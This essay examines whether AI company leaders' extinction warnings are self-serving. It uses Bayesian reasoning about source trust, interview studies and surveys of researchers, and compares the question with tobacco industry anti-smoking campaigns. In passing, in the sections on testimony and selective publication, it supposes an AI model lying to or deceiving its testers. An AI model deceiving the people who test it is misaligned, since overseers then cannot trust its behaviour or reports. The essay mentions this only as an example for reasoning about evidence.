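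The distraction charge is also mainly about journalists and governments. A legislative committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one less day for deepfakes, whereas a reader can worry about both. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to the charge as it applies to governments. It reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to influence policy, more than named any other method.

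But their examples had little to do with extinction. They described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety comes at the expense of innovation. A researcher in AI ethics complained that discussion of text and image generators left out policing, surveillance and military uses. The companies do seem to draw governments' attention away from some harms, but mostly by talking about China and economic growth. This evidence fits Mulgan's version of the charge better than Kayser-Bril's. Mulgan accuses the industry of supporting ethics centers and research on the safety of AI models nearly always in place of legislation, a tactic that would work even if nobody mentioned extinction.

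### Do the companies want rules that shut out rivals?

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually have in mind a theory, dating back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, that established companies support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any policy that harms the public because of industry influence, including having no rules at all.

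Most of the experts interviewed feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had no reason to seek protection from competitors because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which alone keeps most newcomers out. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy on AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

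The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and the first of those two reasons no longer holds, because the leading companies now have large businesses to protect. The experts also described a subtler form of capture. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money to catch up. Others worried that voluntary commitments, such as the safety policy Anthropic wrote for itself in 2023, were setting the agenda for later regulation.

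The companies' lobbying mostly counts against the accusation. Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies that support it in public are much less supportive in private. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers. The governor vetoed it. But the bill would have applied only to the most expensive models, so it offered large companies little protection from startups. They might still welcome a different law that gave them such protection.

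Rules can also help large companies even if nobody planned it. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI "less transparent and more consolidated". If so, people who want competition have a reason to oppose those decisions, whether greed or fear motivated them.

Some of the accusers also have a financial or political interest in the debate. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose complaints about capture serve their own interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, writes that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", possibly on behalf of large technology companies, because they want AI left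 unregulated. These interests don't prove the accusation false, just as Anthropic's don't disprove its warnings, but a listener who discounts Amodei because he profits from AI should discount these accusers for the same reason.

### Technology executives who play the risk down

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against all three accusations in late 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should have been eager to join in, but nearly all of them played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared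 AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found only one current head of a giant technology company, Musk, who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

By the summer of 2025 the disagreement was a public feud. Fortune (2025) described an "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp", and reported on an emotional podcast interview in which Amodei escalated his quarrel with Huang.

Lovely also pointed out that Altman had become more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. Lovely thought that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation had pushed company heads toward optimism. That pressure would be odd if their warnings had been good for business.

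The argument works well against the idea of an industry-wide plot, but less well against the suspicion that the warnings help particular companies. Microsoft and Amazon had profitable businesses long before the AI boom, while a young AI company has to convince investors and researchers that it is about to change the world. Altman's record also fits a less generous interpretation, in which he stressed the risk of extinction when OpenAI needed idealistic staff and donors, and stopped when he needed customers and friendly politicians. The trend toward optimism also did not last, since Amodei's warnings became more severe in 2026, when his company was far larger.

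### Independent experts and early warnings

Alexander first argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also names Hinton and Bengio, and several researchers who gave up well-paid jobs at AI companies and kept warning about the danger. If employees, former employees and people who never worked in the industry all share a fear, the employees' salaries don't explain it well.

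Some of these experts are less independent than Alexander suggests. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak more freely. Academics often depend on AI companies for funding and for the computing power needed to research large models. Experts named academia as a channel of industry influence in 10 of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. A determined skeptic could therefore dismiss the survey too, but would have to explain why companies that mostly lobby against regulation would pay professors to make policymakers more afraid of AI.

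His second argument is that company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped organizations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, so Brockman evidently did not see the warnings as a way to do either.

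Alexander adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is plausible, since a company that says it may kill its customers gives them a reason to leave and governments a reason to shut it down. But executives sometimes adopt bad strategies, so this is the weakest of his arguments.

The early warnings are good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but not that he is right. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, concedes that people in the industry who warn of doom are sincere, but denies that this is a reason to believe them. He says that almost the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew out of online discussions of reasoning and superintelligent AI. The suspicion is that the movement has skewed their beliefs, which psychologists would call a knowledge bias. The 2013 debate helps to clear Amodei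 of lying, but it strengthens this suspicion because it shows him discussing the end of the world with Yudkowsky, one of the movement's founders, years before there was any model like Mythos to study.

A sincere warning can also be profitable. Amodei could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still find in 2026 that his fear impresses buyers. This can happen without anyone planning it, because investors who expect AI to transform the world tend to fund founders who expect the same, and such founders are more likely than most people to think it could go terribly wrong. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described something similar in academia, where companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind.

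### Whether motives matter to the risk

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the dispute over motives is mostly irrelevant. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they accept that some cynicism about company heads is justified, and note that Altman did not repeat his 2015 warning about humanity's survival when he addressed Congress in 2023. But they argue that an executive's reasons for speaking cannot change how a machine would behave. The danger could be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable, so people have to study the technology to find out.

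They also cite themselves as counterexamples to the theory that warnings about AI are marketing. They warned against building smarter-than-human AI years before the companies existed, told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that motives do not settle the question, but motives matter more when a company also recommends a policy. An airline might support strict maintenance rules because they would ground its cheaper rivals. The rules might still prevent crashes, or they might only add costly paperwork. Passengers could believe bad maintenance is dangerous and still oppose those rules. Likewise, someone can accept Amodei's account of the risk but reject his proposals because they would favor Anthropic or because they are too weak. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called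 the proposals Amodei published in September 2026 "relatively toothless".

Advice to examine the arguments is hard to follow for people who cannot check a technical argument and have to rely partly on who is speaking. For them, an AI company's stake in the answer is a legitimate reason to give its word less weight. But its warning is not a reason to think the danger is smaller than if it had said nothing, unless companies with safe products are more likely to give warnings than companies with dangerous ones.

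## How much should a distrusted source count against an argument?

The heads of the AI companies gave no reasons when they signed the 2023 extinction statement. People who believed it were taking the signatories' word, which philosophers call relying on testimony. In an argument, the speaker also gives reasons that listeners can check. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is an argument, so a reader who has never heard of them can still look for a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.

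A speaker's interests matter a great deal for judging testimony, because the listener has little other evidence, but they matter less for judging an argument, whose validity doesn't depend on who makes it. Most warnings about AI combine testimony and argument. Suppose a company reports that its model lied to testers, and argues that a more capable model could lie without getting caught. Readers can assess the argument themselves, but they have to trust the company about the test.

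### When a speaker's interest is a fair objection

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim only by where it came from. The philosopher Kevin Klement argues that reasoning from a belief's origin can be sound, but is far more likely to be sound when used to support the belief than to discredit it. One likely reason is that a reliable origin is evidence for a belief, while an unreliable one isn't evidence either way. For example, a stopped clock that reads noon gives no reason to think that it is or isn't noon.

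The circumstantial ad hominem is a closely related mistake, in which a critic rejects a position because it seems self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories pollute no more than the law allows. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving even though they could be sound. Someone who concludes that AI is safe because Amodei profits from a company that calls it dangerous makes the same mistake.

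Logic textbooks usually treat personal attacks as irrelevant to an argument, a view that David Hitchcock disputes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. Oaksford and Hahn (2013) argue in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* that the force of an attack depends partly on what the listener already knows. If a woman urges someone to invest in her company, it is highly relevant that she is a sociopath, because an outsider can't inspect the company's books. But when a doctor who smokes tells a patient to quit, the habit is irrelevant because everyone already knows that smoking is harmful.

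Oaksford and Hahn also calculate how much a listener's starting belief matters. A listener who is 50% sure of a claim and hears it from an almost perfectly reliable speaker should become 99.5% sure. If the listener then learns that the speaker is only 50% likely to be reliable, their confidence should drop to 75%. For a listener who started at 80%, it should drop only from 99.9% to 92%. Most people have no settled view about human extinction from AI, so they are closer to the listener who started at 50%, and an attack on the speaker will reasonably affect them more.

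Critics can fairly point to a company's financial interest when the company asks people to take its word. But it is a fallacy to treat that interest as proof that the company's claim is false, or as an excuse to ignore reasons that anyone could check.

### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. A listener who sees a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe gives the risk odds of 1 to 4. On hearing a warning, the listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

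new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a disinterested expert would warn the public with probability 0.8 if the risk were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a warning raises the listener's odds that the risk is real from 1:4 (20%) to 4:4 (50%).

The same listener thinks an AI company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk were real, because warnings impress investors. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so the belief stays at 20%. The listener has discounted the warning completely but is no less worried than before.

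A warning can lower the listener's belief below 20% only if the listener thinks companies are more likely to warn when the risk isn't real than when it is. That suspicion is coherent, since a company with a dangerous product might keep quiet to avoid regulation, while a company with an ordinary one might exaggerate its power. If the listener put the probability of a warning at 0.6 when the risk is real and 0.9 when it isn't, the belief would fall to about 14%.

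But the listener would then have to treat silence as evidence of the risk. A critic who thinks AI is less dangerous because Amodei warns about it, for example, should think it more dangerous if he stops. With the same numbers, a company would stay silent with probability 0.4 if the risk were real and 0.1 if it were not, so its silence should raise the listener's belief in the risk to 50%.

Bayes' rule also supports believing people more when they speak against their own interests, just as students gave more credence to the criminal who wanted stronger law enforcement. People seldom say something that damages them unless they believe it, so a well-informed speaker rarely makes such a statement when it is false.

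### Doubts about an expert's independence

The disinterested expert raised the listener's belief to 50% even though the listener gave the company's word no weight. Distrust of AI companies reduces the expert's credibility only if the listener suspects the expert speaks for one of them.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) handles a source of uncertain reliability by averaging over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the listener sees a 50% chance that the source warns 90% of the time whether or not the risk is real, and a 50% chance that it warns 80% of the time when the risk is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the risk is real, the probability of a warning is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.5, and the listener's belief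 rises only from 20% to about 28%.

The table gives the result for other degrees of suspicion.

| Chance that the expert speaks for the company | Belief after the expert's warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a 10% suspicion that the expert's warning really comes from the company reduces its effect by almost a quarter, because the company warns so readily that a small chance of hearing from it adds a lot of false alarms.

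Greater expertise would not solve the problem. Hahn and colleagues show that there is a limit to how much a partly reliable source can change a belief, however strong the evidence it reports. Even if the expert were infallible, and warned only and always when the risk was real, the listener with a 50% suspicion would reach only 35%. This limit applies to what the listener has to take on trust, so the expert's employer no longer matters if the expert gives reasons that the listener can verify alone.

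The warning also makes the expert look less independent. The listener thinks a company would warn nine times out of ten, but expects an independent expert to do so only about a third of the time, because the listener considers the risk unlikely. After hearing the warning, the listener should see a 74% chance that the expert speaks for the company, up from 50%. For someone who already thought the risk 80% likely, that chance would rise only to 57%. Two reasonable people can hear the same expert and disagree about the expert's honesty because they already disagreed about AI.

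Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found a similar pattern in real listeners. They asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months, and the average answer was 32%. Participants then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash, which made them think a crash more likely but the economist less reliable. When a second and third economist agreed, the first regained credibility. Another 100 people reacted the same way in a second experiment.

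Most listeners find the claim that AI could cause human extinction at least as surprising as a prediction of a stock market crash. The first people to make it will probably lose some credibility, even if nobody suspects them of working for an AI company. Agreement from other experts should help them regain it, as long as listeners think those experts made up their own minds.

### Ten warnings from one funder

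*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent when no source's report depends on what the others report. If two disinterested experts independently warn the listener in the example, the belief rises from 20% to 80%, and a third expert raises it to 94%. But if a single funder pays all the experts, the listener may wonder how many separate opinions there are. After ten warnings, the listener's belief varies enormously depending on the answer.

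| What the listener thinks of the ten experts | Belief after ten warnings |
|---|---|
| All are disinterested and independent | Over 99.99% |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of speaking for a company | 95% |
| All repeat the conclusion of one disinterested expert | 50% |
| There is a 50% chance that one company speaks through all ten | 22% |

A listener who has separate doubts about each expert should still end up nearly convinced, because it is unlikely that all ten are company spokespeople. A listener who suspects that one company is behind the whole group should hardly move, ending up 22% confident that the risk is real. That is lower than the 28% for a listener who heard only one expert under the same suspicion. Perfect agreement suggests coordination, because ten independent experts who each have an 80% chance of warning about a real risk would all do so only 11% of the time, while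 ten spokespeople for one company would nearly always agree.

AI researchers are far from unanimous about the risk. In the survey that Alexander cites, many put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster below 10%. Skeptics can point to this disagreement as a weakness in the case for worrying, but it is also some evidence that nobody is telling the researchers what to say.

A common funder can also make ten warnings weaker evidence than their number suggests, just by choosing people who already agree with it. The ten people may all be sincere and may never have spoken to each other, but a listener who hears only from them will get a misleading idea of what researchers in general think.

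Experts can also depend on each other without a common funder. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that use the same evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources that share a background. It illustrates the first kind with two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a thunderstorm. Alex's prediction raises a listener's belief that there will be a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82% if she read a different forecast from Alex, but only to 76% if she read the same one. Her agreement still adds something in the second case because it makes it more likely that Alex reported the forecast correctly.

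The equivalent for AI would be several professors who all cite the same experiment by an AI company. They can confirm that the experiment was well designed, but their agreement is less reassuring than a second experiment would be. Pilditch and colleagues report that ordinary people tend to miss this kind of redundancy, so people probably give such professors too much weight.

People seem to be better at taking sources' shared backgrounds into account. In their first experiment, Madsen and colleagues told participants that the three economists predicting a crash had all studied at the same school and followed the same economic models. Participants' belief in a crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a bad reputation. But when three biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already thought likely, learning that they shared a school lowered belief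 only if the school had a bad reputation.

Karpf's complaint that almost the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement is an objection of this kind. It justifies giving the members' agreement less weight than their number would suggest, and the salmon result suggests that it will hurt the argument's credibility most among people who already find the risk implausible. The complaint applies much less to Hinton and Bengio, who built their reputations in mainstream neural network research.

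### Do people reason like this?

In experiments on simpler topics, people come fairly close to following Bayes' rule. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 British sixth-form students short dialogues, such as one in which Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe. Dave's evidence was either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and he had read about it either in the journal Science or in a mass email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. They gave higher ratings when the source was better and when the evidence was stronger, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. Bayes' rule predicts this because an unreliable source weakens whatever evidence it passes on.

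Hahn and colleagues then asked 120 undergraduates how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after they read a message from either a consumer watchdog or the same junk email address. The watchdog was more persuasive when the message relied on endorsements from athletes, but had no significant advantage when the message gave the drink's glucose content and the results of scientific tests.

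This is encouraging for distrusted sources with good arguments, but only 20 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The students also couldn't check the scientific tests described in the junk email, and they may have given it too much credit because it sounded precise. If people treat AI companies the same way, a warning full of test results could persuade them even when they should ask who ran the tests.

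Oaksford and Hahn studied what happens when someone attacks a source after people have heard its argument. In their experiment, 32 students read dialogues in which one person had heard a case for some claim, such as that Ford cars drive better, and another replied that the man who made the case knew nothing about cars. The students' ratings of how strongly the first person should believe the claim averaged 50% before the attack and 37% after it. The Bayesian model fitted the ratings well. But the attacker also said the claim was certainly false, which may account for part of the drop. And because Oaksford and Hahn inferred people's starting beliefs from the model instead of measuring them, the results don't show whether some attacks left people more doubtful than if they had heard nothing.

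None of these topics divides people politically, and nobody in the experiments had a long-standing grudge against the source. People may reason less carefully about companies they resent.

Bayesian models also have trouble with claims that people hear third-hand, which is how most of the public learns about AI risk. Pilditch and colleagues imagine that a third friend, Danny, talks to Alex and Jessie and then predicts a storm. The listener hears only from Danny. How much his prediction is worth depends on whether he noticed that Alex and Jessie had used the same forecast. The model can't work this out, so whoever builds it has to put the answer in. A newspaper reader who learns that "experts are worried" likewise has no formula for deciding how much to trust the journalist's summary.

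### What a company can leave out

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to set motives aside and study the technology. Skeptical listeners can reasonably reply that a company can mislead them without saying anything false, because it decides which experiments to run and which results to publish. Readers can check every published result, find no mistakes and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a frightening result turns up in 50% of tests on a dangerous model and 10% of tests on a harmless one. A single test with this result has a likelihood ratio of 5, which should raise a reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 20% to 56%. But if the company ran thirty tests and published only the most frightening, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such result even if the model were harmless. The likelihood ratio is then barely above 1, and the belief should rise to only 21%.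 The published test looks the same in both cases, so readers need to know how many tests the company ran, and usually only the company can tell them.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased were real, and an expert could have confirmed each of them. But the expert would not have learned from this that the model raised four false alarms in curl, or how much of its success came from an unusually expensive search.

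A careful listener can allow for the fact that speakers choose which evidence to present. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) models a listener who considers what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. A jury knows that a prosecutor will present the strongest evidence available. If the best the prosecutor can offer is that the defendant owns a coat like the thief's, the jury may reasonably think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. Hahn and colleagues describe the same effect in a reference letter that praises a university applicant only for being punctual and polite, since a referee who knows the applicant well would have mentioned any academic talent.

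Skeptics have a second way to justify becoming less worried after a company's warning. If a company wants to frighten people and can produce only a contrived laboratory test, perhaps it has nothing better. But this inference assumes the company would publish any stronger evidence it had, and it might have good reasons not to. A company that found its model could help design a biological weapon would be reckless to publish the details, and its lawyers might prefer that it say nothing.

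Selective publication can also make AI look safer than it is. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to publish reassuring test results and withhold frightening ones. Someone who thinks AI companies will do anything for money should consider this possibility too. Distrust of a company's evidence is a reason to be less certain in general, but whether it should make someone more or less worried depends on which results they think the company would rather hide.

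Some arguments about AI risk depend much more than others on what companies choose to publish. A claim about how often a model deceives its testers rests on data that the company controls, so skeptical listeners have good grounds to demand outside testing before they accept it. They have much weaker grounds for refusing to consider the argument that people might fail to control a machine much smarter than themselves. That argument rests mainly on general premises that anyone can dispute, and plenty of critics have an interest in finding the flaws. If a company leaves the best objections out of its own essay, critics such as LeCun and Marcus can still publish them.

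## Tobacco: what happens when a distrusted industry warns about its own product

Tobacco companies denied or played down the dangers of smoking for decades, so people who stopped believing them had reason to think smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. Distrust of AI companies can have the opposite effect, because the heads of these companies call their own product dangerous, and people who stop believing them lose a reason to worry.

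Suppose a smoker thinks it 50% likely that cigarettes cause cancer, and the tobacco companies' denials lower that estimate to 20%. If the smoker then learns that the companies would have denied it whether or not it was true, the estimate should return to 50%. It might go higher if the companies hid evidence, because that evidence presumably pointed to harm. By contrast, people who discount an AI company's warning return to the lower estimate of the risk they had before hearing it.

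The tobacco companies hid evidence, and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found them guilty of racketeering. They had sold "light" cigarettes as healthier, although years of internal documents suggested they knew otherwise (Simpson and Burton, 2022, *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*). But in 1998 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, began paying for advertisements that told teenagers not to smoke, and from 2017 a court order made the largest US tobacco companies publish warnings. These advertisements and warnings resemble the AI companies' warnings more closely than the tobacco companies' denials do.

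### "Think. Don't Smoke" and "truth"

Philip Morris spent more than $100 million a year on its youth anti-smoking campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit that came out of a legal settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states, launched a rival campaign called "truth". *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) describes how the two differed. In the Philip Morris advertisements, young role models explained why they didn't smoke, but didn't mention addiction or long-term illness. Legacy's advertisements showed rebellious teenagers confronting the industry. The most effective one, "Body Bags", told viewers that tobacco companies sell a product that kills 1,200 people a day. Legacy assumed that teenagers often smoke to show independence, and tried to direct their rebellion at the companies instead.

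*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), from the same research team, compared telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds from before "truth" began (3,439 teenagers) and ten months into it (6,233). Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements were consistently more likely to hold anti-tobacco beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were generally no more likely to hold them, and were more likely to be open to smoking. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, agreement with the beliefs that "truth" promoted rose by 6.6% to 26.4%. One of the largest increases was in the belief that tobacco companies lie about health risks, which was less common among teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements.

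Legacy paid for the surveys, and its president, Cheryl Healton, was one of the researchers, so here too a sponsor was evaluating its own campaign. The researchers also surveyed different teenagers each time, and those already curious about smoking may have been more likely to notice a cigarette company's advertisements.

Following the same people over time reduces this problem. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, analyzed 16,327 students who completed three surveys between 2000 and 2002. They compared students who often saw a campaign with those who rarely did, allowing for differences in earlier attitudes, family and friends. "Low-risk" students had never tried smoking and had firmly decided against it. The table shows the difference in odds.

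| Outcome | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Came to intend to smoke soon | 52% lower | 76% higher |
| Started smoking | 25% lower | No significant difference |
| Believed smoking kills a third of those who start by 18 (low-risk students) | About twice as high | 41% higher |
| Believed the same (other students) | 84% higher | No significant difference |

The company's campaign did not make students think smoking was less deadly. Low-risk students who saw it often were more likely to believe smoking was dangerous, and other students showed no significant change. The only bad result concerned students' intention to smoke soon, but three other questions about future smoking showed no such pattern, and students who saw the campaign often were no more likely to start smoking.

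These results depend on what students remembered seeing. Davis and colleagues had data from an experiment that gave extra "truth" advertising to randomly chosen communities. The extra advertising barely changed how many students remembered the campaign, and it produced no significant difference in smoking between communities. Some of the apparent benefit of "truth" may therefore reflect existing differences between students who remember anti-smoking advertisements and students who don't.

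Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded advertising*, used television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than students' memory, to estimate how many of the companies' anti-smoking advertisements students saw. They matched the ratings to surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what students believed or did. Among 10th and 12th graders, however, each additional advertisement aimed at parents that students saw on average over four months was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days and 7% lower odds of seeing smoking as harmful.

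This result is the closest any of these studies comes to a boomerang effect, in which a warning backfires. But distrust of the companies doesn't explain it well, because the same companies paid for the advertisements aimed at young people, which had no such effect. Teenagers may instead have disliked seeing a company advise their parents on how to handle them.

### Did the sponsor or the content make the difference?

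Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign and the "truth" campaign had different messages as well as different sponsors, so comparing them can't show how much harm the Philip Morris name did. Some teenagers disliked the company's advertisements without knowing who had made them. Florida had its own "Truth" campaign before the national one, and many young people there apparently took the Philip Morris advertisements for the state's. Holtz (2002) reports in *Consider the Source* that they asked why the state's campaign had "gone lame". In focus groups for three other states, teenagers complained that the Philip Morris advertisements lacked substance and didn't explain what smoking does to people.

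The company's name did not spoil its advertisements for every teenager. The companion report by Farrelly and colleagues scored teenagers' reactions from 0 to 4, based on whether an advertisement was convincing, held their attention, gave good reasons not to smoke and got them talking to friends. Among teenagers who had firmly decided not to smoke, "truth" scored 2.86 and the company's "Think. Don't Smoke" scored 2.73. Among current smokers, the scores were 2.62 and 2.05. The company's wholesome role models had little to offer teenagers who already smoked, regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

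*Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance* (Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues, 2006) tested directly for a boomerang effect. The study randomly assigned 832 students at a California high school to watch five anti-smoking advertisements from a tobacco company, five from Legacy, or five about drunk driving. Students rated the tobacco companies' advertisements less favorably than Legacy's, but intention to smoke did not differ between the three groups. Students who watched the tobacco companies' advertisements came away with a better opinion of those companies. The experiment measured only immediate reactions, and the advertisements still differed in content as well as sponsor.

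Researchers separated the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the message in an experiment with 270 people. They changed the sponsor's name on advertisements urging smokers to quit, some made by a tobacco company and some by public health agencies. Participants found the same advertisement less credible, and therefore less effective, when it carried a tobacco company's name. The public health advertisements, which were more direct about the consequences of smoking, recovered part of the credibility they lost under the tobacco name. The name mattered most to nonsmokers, who had less at stake, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. But participants rated how effective the advertisements seemed, and a person can find an advertisement ineffective without doubting that smoking kills.

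Both the sponsor and the content therefore seem to matter, and the sponsor also chooses the content. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth smoking prevention programs, admitted at a trial that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18, whereas public health campaigns try to persuade people never to start. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) found in Philip Morris's internal documents that concern about regulation had driven its interest in preventing youth smoking. A teenager who suspected that the company would leave out the most persuasive facts would have been right, and had good reason to look for a better source, but no reason to think the missing facts were false.

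### Warnings that a court ordered

Kessler's 2006 ruling required the companies to publish "corrective statements" on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke, and the companies' manipulation of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine. Each statement originally opened by saying that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies appealed for 11 years and got this wording changed, which may have weakened the statements, according to *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020). The statements appeared in newspapers and on television from November 2017, and later on company websites and cigarette packs. About 200,000 shops displayed them on signs from October 2023 to June 2025, according to the American Cancer Society's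 *Advances in Tobacco Control*.

A warning that a company publishes under a court order is not evidence of what the company believes, because the company has to publish it either way. Readers who distrust Philip Morris can rely on the court's judgment instead. In principle, then, a court order should keep readers from discounting a warning because of the company's name on it.

In an experiment before the statements ran, Andrews, Burton and colleagues showed smokers and nonsmokers several versions that health groups had proposed to the court. Reading the statements could strengthen antismoking beliefs. The actual campaign had much less effect. A team that included Andrews and Burton questioned more than 600 people, about half of them smokers, in November 2017 and again in June 2018. Simpson and Burton report that only 20% remembered seeing any of the statements, and that even those people's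 beliefs did not change.

The researchers blamed the presentation: plain blocks of text in newspapers and on television channels that few young adults watched. They also suspected that most participants already believed smoking was harmful, so the statements told them little that was new. Neither explanation involves distrust. The panel data can't rule distrust out, but it can't explain the response of people who never saw the warnings.

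Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues found a larger audience in an early 2019 national survey of 5,309 adults, including 610 smokers. About 46% of all adults and 67% of smokers reported seeing the statements. Smokers who had seen several of them had roughly twice the odds of seriously considering quitting within six months, though the estimate is very uncertain (1.1 to 4.3 times). They were no more likely to have tried to quit in the past year. Smokers who are thinking about quitting probably pay more attention to warnings, so the statements may not have changed anyone's plans.

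Only one of the surveys measured whether people believed what they read. In 2024, about a third of US adults had noticed the signs in shops, and 53.6% of that group trusted the information. That is low for facts that doctors have accepted for generations. But the survey did not compare the signs with identical ones from a health agency, so distrust of the tobacco companies may not be the reason. People who thought health recommendations often conflict were less likely to trust the signs, which suggests a broader doubt about health advice.

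### Reduced-risk products and research paid for by tobacco companies

Tobacco companies now also claim that some of their products are less harmful than cigarettes. In the United States, they need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use such claims in marketing. By March 2021, the FDA had allowed the makers of General Snus, a tobacco pouch for the mouth, to say it carried lower risks than cigarettes, according to *Will E-Cigarette Modified Risk Messages with a Nicotine Warning Polarize Smokers’ Beliefs*. It had also allowed the makers of IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, to say that switching reduces exposure to harmful substances. If distrust of the companies stops smokers from believing these claims, some may keep smoking instead of switching to something safer.

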